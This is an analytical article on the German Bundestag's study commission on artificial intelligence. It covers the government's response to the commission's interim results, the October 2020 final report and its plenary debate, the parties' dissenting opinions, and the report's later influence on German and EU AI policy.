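In March 2020 the Greens submitted an interpellation with 30 questions (Drucksache 19/18234) to find out what the government had done with the results of the first round. Christmann and colleagues argued that the government should act on recommendations while the commission was still working, because AI was developing so fast. As far as they knew, the government had never taken up the recommendations of the earlier internet commission, and they did not want this to happen again.

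The questions followed the summaries closely. Christmann had chaired the health group, and ten of the questions each addressed one of its ten recommendations. The Greens asked, for instance, whether the government would draw up a strategy for AI in health and fund it for five years, and how patients would be able to refuse AI. They repeatedly asked who was responsible, how much money was available and, if the government planned nothing, why not.

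The government answered the first 25 questions together in Drucksache 19/18616 of 14 April 2020. It told Christmann and colleagues that it did not base its actions on provisional reports or assess them in public, because doing so would pre-empt the commission's final report, the debate in the Bundestag and the government's own revision of its AI strategy. It did not name any recommendation that it had carried out or rejected.

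The government had some reason to refuse. The summaries were provisional and left out most of the minority's objections, so endorsing them would have meant taking sides in an unfinished parliamentary debate. But this does not explain why it answered none of the questions. The Greens had also asked which government projects already matched the recommendations, and the government could have listed these without judging the commission's work.

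The government wanted to complete the revised strategy in the first half of 2020 and said that all available reports by relevant bodies would feed into it. The commission's final report was not due until after the summer. If both had kept to schedule, the government could have used only the provisional results on which it declined to comment.

The answers to the last five questions were somewhat more concrete. The ministries for research, economic affairs and labour jointly coordinated measures under the strategy. The government was in contact with the European Commission about AI, but wanted to wait for the study commission's final report before discussing its findings there. It also described a funding programme for women early in their careers in AI research. The projects had been selected and were awaiting final approval, but the government did not answer the Greens' questions about how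 many researchers it would support, for how long and with how much money. The programme could not count as a response to the study commission, because the research ministry had announced it in June 2019, six months before the first summaries appeared.

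## The final report of October 2020, its reception and its effects

### Handover, vote and debate

Daniela Kolbe, the commission's chair, handed the final report to Bundestag President Wolfgang Schäuble in Berlin on 28 October 2020, and the Bundestag published it that day as Drucksache 19/23700. The Bundestag's *Übergabe von Berichten* (2020), a captioned photograph, shows them with the report. In the SPD-Fraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), René Röspel said the report was a good 800 pages long and conceded that the members had sometimes argued. Schröder and Röspel (2020) counted 71 dissenting opinions in the report and six replies to them.

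The Bundestag debated the report for an hour on the morning of 5 November 2020. According to its *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020), the parliamentary groups had already voted on the report in the commission. Die Linke abstained, while the AfD voted in favour and attached several opinions of its own. Speakers from the other four groups all backed the report. Nobody gave a count of individual votes.

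No group had tabled a motion for the plenary, so Schäuble closed the item by declaring that the Bundestag had taken note of the report. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP counted more than 230 recommendations, and the Bundestag gave no instructions on any of them. Kolbe appealed to the MPs responsible for health, the economy, labour, transport and other fields to read the parts that concerned them.

Speakers spent a surprising amount of the hour on Die Linke's abstention. Daniela Kluckert of the FDP accused the party of refusing a compromise that included many of its demands, and Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU called the abstention incomprehensible. Their complaint is weak, because a group that disagrees with important parts of a text has an obvious reason not to vote for the whole, and Durz himself said it was perfectly all right for Die Linke to write dissenting opinions. Jan Korte of Die Linke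 called out to the last speaker to say something more about the abstention.

### What the commission meant by AI

The commission avoided defining artificial intelligence but did describe it. In the passages that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, AI systems are intelligent systems designed by humans and made of hardware, software or both. They are meant to solve complex problems in the digital or physical world by collecting and analysing data and then acting suitably. The description is somewhat circular, since it explains artificial intelligence in terms of "intelligent systems". The commission narrowed it by using "AI system" to mean a learning system, which humans configure only at the start and which then trains on data to perform its task.

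It also wrote that such systems continuously adapt how they work. Some do, but developers often train a system once and then leave it unchanged in use. The difference matters for the rules because a system that keeps changing needs repeated checks even if nobody modifies it.

The commission wrote only briefly about machines with general abilities. It said that no existing AI system came close to human abilities and that scientists disagreed about how close such systems could ever come. It reported that human-level AI was considered very unlikely in the short or medium term, and therefore concentrated on "weak" AI that was already in use or realistic within a few years. The forecast looks poor in hindsight, since by late 2026 AI systems could match or beat skilled people at much of programming and mathematics.

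The report's guiding idea was human-centred AI. The commission meant that AI applications should above all serve human well-being and dignity and benefit society, and that they should preserve or even strengthen people's control over their own lives. In the executive summary published by the Bundestag, the commission also argued that people would trust such AI and therefore accept it, which would make "AI made in Europe" a commercial success. That success would keep AI built on other values from shaping European society. Each step is plausible, but the second half of the argument depends on European companies being able to build competitive systems, which the commission doubted in several places.

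All the groups could agree on the idea, partly because it is so general. Marc Jongen of the AfD read the commission's sentence aloud in the plenary, asked who would not want that, and said everything depended on how one defined the benefit to society. The commission was more specific in its chapter on ethics, which singled out eight principles, including autonomy, responsibility, transparency and freedom from discrimination. It drew on a study of 84 documents on AI ethics, 73 of which mentioned transparency or something similar. Only 13 mentioned dignity, which the commission had placed at the centre of its own approach.

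### Recommendations across all fields

On data, the commission generally wanted to keep the balance between privacy and innovation struck by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It proposed codes of conduct and certification to give certainty to companies that did not know how to apply the GDPR to AI. It said lawmakers should evaluate these voluntary commitments after five years and replace them with legal rules if necessary. The commission also wanted lawmakers to examine whether deliberately re-identifying people in anonymised data should become a criminal offence.

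The commission thought highly of German AI research but found that the country's leading institutions were not very visible internationally and that Germany had a lot of catching up to do in pay and working conditions for top researchers. It called for far more funding, jointly with other European states, and for permanent posts and structures for basic research at universities. It gave no figure for the funding in the executive summary.

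The commission saw no urgent need for new liability law. It considered the existing rules fundamentally suitable for compensating people harmed by an AI system, provided that standards made the processes inside such systems traceable. This condition matters because an injured person usually has to show what went wrong, and the commission had written in its opening chapter that the behaviour of AI systems is often hard for humans to follow.

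The report's recommendations on risk were a compromise. The commission warned against treating all AI systems with suspicion and wanted to confine special requirements to high-risk applications. It recommended that transparency requirements depend on how critical a system was in its particular use, and that the authorities that already supervised a sector and knew it well also supervise AI there. The commission could not agree on the Data Ethics Commission's proposal to sort AI systems into general risk classes in advance. The two approaches are closer than they appear, because someone still has to decide beforehand which applications count as high-risk.

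To prevent discrimination, the commission wanted developers to adopt the methods researchers had already found for detecting it. It also wanted people affected by an AI-based decision to receive enough information to exercise their rights and challenge the decision.

In the report's chapter on public administration, the commission argued that authorities could not use neural networks or other learning systems where an official has discretion. Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, lets people challenge the state's decisions in court. To review a discretionary decision, the court must know the main considerations behind it, which learning systems did not yet reveal. Full automation was possible only where a law provided for it and left no room for judgement. The commission found no legal rule for the more common case in which AI merely advises an official. It thought the need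 for one depended on how often officials simply followed the advice, and it recommended research to find out.

In its discussion of sustainability, the commission noted that AI could make traffic and energy networks more efficient but also used a great deal of power. It quoted a technology magazine's estimate that training one very large neural network could cause more than 300 tonnes of CO2 emissions, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car. The estimate depends on the assumed electricity mix and describes an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to ordinary systems. The commission recommended a study of how much CO2 AI could save in energy, industry, agriculture, housing and transport. It also recommended disclosure of the electricity and resources that AI technologies consume over their whole life cycle.

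### The dissenting opinions

Members disagreed more on some subjects than on others. Kolbe told the plenary that they had largely agreed on health, while Petra Sitte of Die Linke said the potential for conflict had been especially great in the project groups on work and the economy. Several speakers explained in the debate why their parliamentary groups had dissented.

Data policy divided the governing coalition. Nadine Schön said that the CDU/CSU wanted to move from using as little data as possible to using data carefully, with shared pools and trustees who would manage data for others. She argued that nobody could build AI without such a store of data. The majority wanted to clarify the GDPR but keep its principles. Elvan Korkmaz-Emre of the SPD said she had read with some astonishment dissenting opinions that would abolish two of these principles, data minimisation and the rule that data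 may be used only for a stated purpose. She replied that the GDPR protects people, not data. Germany also cannot change the principles of an EU regulation by itself, which was a practical obstacle for the CDU/CSU.

The CDU/CSU members dissented a second time, from the chapter on people and society and from the recommendations on media markets. The executive summary lists the signatories but not their reasons. They were likely objecting to a digital tax on the AI-based services of platforms and social media companies, which the majority had recommended in the chapter on people and society to protect media diversity. Little else in that chapter concerns media markets.

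The SPD and the FDP both dissented on regulation, but with opposite objections. Korkmaz-Emre wanted several levels of rules because Instagram filters and autonomous weapons pose very different risks. She argued that lawmakers should first establish the risk to individuals and society, and only then set requirements, gradually and based on evidence. In her view, this would work only if those who use algorithmic systems disclose that they do. She credited the opinion to the expert member Jan Kuhlen and his association D64. The CDU/CSU agreed that the particular use of a system matters but opposed finely graded risk classes.

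Brandenburg said the FDP had used dissenting opinions sparingly and had objected above all to regulation in advance. He argued that AI was not yet common enough in Germany for citizens to judge it for themselves, and that the country was not a leader in many fields. He compared Germany to a runner who is last in a race and demands a speed limit for the others. The comparison reflects a real worry about burdening German companies, but it is a weaker argument against European rules, which also apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe.

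Sitte gave two main reasons for Die Linke's position. First, she said the majority had repeatedly put Germany's appeal as a business location ahead of the common good. Her group dissented from the chapter on business and work, although the majority had recommended public money for AI projects that benefit society, stronger co-determination and an expert commission on social security in the next electoral term. The two sides therefore disagreed about how much weight these aims should have relative to growth.

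Her second reason concerned autonomous weapons. The majority asked the government to keep working towards their worldwide *Ächtung*, a diplomatic term for outlawing something, in a form that as many states as possible could join. Sitte found the word far too vague and wanted the government to demand an immediate ban. The English executive summary obscures this difference by translating the recommendation as a "worldwide ban".

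The AfD's Peter Felser called the report the lowest common denominator of all the parliamentary groups. His group wanted Europe to have its own hardware, software and networks, because it considered human-centred AI impossible on American and Chinese technology. It also feared that AI would be used to suppress unwelcome opinions online. The majority shared the goal of technological sovereignty but rejected the AfD's proposal for a single central AI campus, which Jongen described as a German MIT. It preferred European centres based on broad networks of research and industry. Kluckert, who had chaired the mobility group, said the AfD had not written a line or led a discussion there. Jongen called out from his seat that this was unbelievable.

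The Greens were among the most satisfied. Anna Christmann said they had pushed for separate chapters on climate protection and the coronavirus and got both. They dissented on social media, where they wanted clear rules for the algorithms that decide who sees which information or disinformation. The majority had addressed part of the same problem by recommending limits on political microtargeting and on upload filters.

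### Reception

The digital industry praised the report on the day of the handover. Achim Berg, the president of Bitkom (2020), called it a mammoth work that gave a unique overview of AI and would remain a standard reference. He praised the overview more than any particular recommendation. A member of Bitkom's management had helped to write the report. The internet industry association eco called for light regulation.

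Lothar Schröder, one of the SPD's experts, gave trade unionists a more detailed assessment. He compared the report with 21 demands of his union ver.di and marked fifteen green, four yellow and two red. The red marks went to the demands for state-funded part-time leave for training and for protection of whistleblowers. Schröder had helped to negotiate the report, and some of his marks are generous. He gave green to the demand that AI must create more jobs than it destroys, although the project group on work had left open whether it would. He also gave green to the demand for a ban on autonomous weapons, although Sitte found the report's wording on this too weak.

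In *Nicht besonders clever*, an article for the weekly Jungle World, Hoffmann (2020) wrote that programs were already producing articles and algorithms were influencing what readers saw, but that the commission had found no convincing answers to the questions this raised for journalism. The media group had offered some answers, such as labelling, but it took a narrow view of automated journalism, which has made her criticism more convincing over time.

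Some of the sharpest criticism of the commission's methods came from its own members. Sitte said the majority had kept the public out for at least a year and a half and let it take part only once there were results. Christmann said the online participation had come far too late, and Brandenburg would have liked more participation. In the executive summary, the commission wrote that all parties had agreed on involving the public, and pointed to the experts' presentations, which anyone could read online. It also wrote that its digital platform dated from spring 2020, about a year and a half after the first meeting, which supports Sitte's account. The pandemic then forced the commission to abandon its planned focus groups.

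Vater and Geitz (2021) compared 40 years of study commission reports and found that the recommendations in recent ones are less concrete. The AI commission's report fits this finding only partly. Its proposals for an expert commission on social security and for a digital tax are concrete enough to check whether the state has acted on them. In many other recommendations, the commission asks the state to promote, strengthen or examine something without specifying a sum, a deadline or a responsible ministry. The Bundestag had asked for concrete proposals in its motion, but the few precise ones were easy to overlook among more than 230 recommendations.

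### Traces of influence

Durz made the clearest claim of influence in the debate of 5 November, when he said the coalition was already carrying out two recommendations. The first concerned the reform of the Network Enforcement Act, the German law on illegal content on social networks. He said the CDU/CSU and the SPD would do everything they could to add a clause giving researchers access to the platforms' data. Durz linked this directly to the report, which is reasonable evidence that the commission at least strengthened the coalition's case.

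His second example, the reform of competition law, is less convincing. Another body, the Commission on Competition Law 4.0, had made extensive proposals in September 2019, three months before the study commission's economy group published its first results. The economy group referred to these proposals in its text. The coalition could have pursued the same reform without the study commission.

Schön suggested that the commission had also influenced public opinion. She cited a survey, which she did not name, in which two out of three people wanted to use the opportunities of AI, compared with about half when the commission began. She admitted that it would be presumptuous to credit the commission alone. A more tangible result was that her parliamentary group had appointed Ronja Kemmer, its spokeswoman on the commission, as its commissioner for AI.

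The government updated its AI strategy in December 2020, weeks after the handover. It had originally planned the update for mid-2020, and the delay gave it time to use the final report. Christmann hoped the government would adopt the commission's European outlook, which she thought more advanced than the nationally oriented strategy. Similar passages in the two texts would be weak evidence that the government drew on the report, because the commission also endorsed projects that the government had already started, including GAIA-X and the labour ministry's AI observatory.

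In the Bundestag, the commission's influence is easiest to trace through its members. Six MPs, including Steier and Röspel, were responsible for the research committee's report on a motion about AI that the plenary had debated in April 2021. At least five of them had worked on the commission, including Brandenburg, Sitte and Christmann. They had studied AI there for two years, though they may not have drawn on the commission's final report.

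Sitte and Anke Domscheit-Berg, who had chaired the project group on the state, later joined other MPs from Die Linke in a motion on the EU AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. The motion, covered in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), called for the Act to regulate AI in a sustainable and socially just way. Sitte had argued for these aims on the commission, often against the majority, so the motion is better evidence of her persistence than of the report's influence.

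The Act, like the report, focuses on high-risk applications, probably because the two had a common source. The European plans were already under way when the study commission wrote its recommendations, which asked Germany to help turn the European Commission's White Paper on AI into a uniform EU strategy on risk. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) concerns a motion by the Greens to speed up the Act's implementation in Germany. The Greens called for "trustworthy" AI, as the study commission had, but the term was common in European policy by then, so the shared wording is not clear evidence that the report influenced them.

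A closer parallel is Drucksache 21/4758, a paper on AI in public administration that the Bundestag published in the electoral term that began in 2025. It points out that it may be impossible to trace how and why an AI system reaches a result, then discusses the use of such systems in discretionary decisions, which a commission on the welfare state had recently proposed. The study commission had ruled out this use in 2020, as long as the systems remained opaque. The paper may draw on the study commission's argument, but anyone who starts from the citizen's right to go to court could arrive at the same problem.
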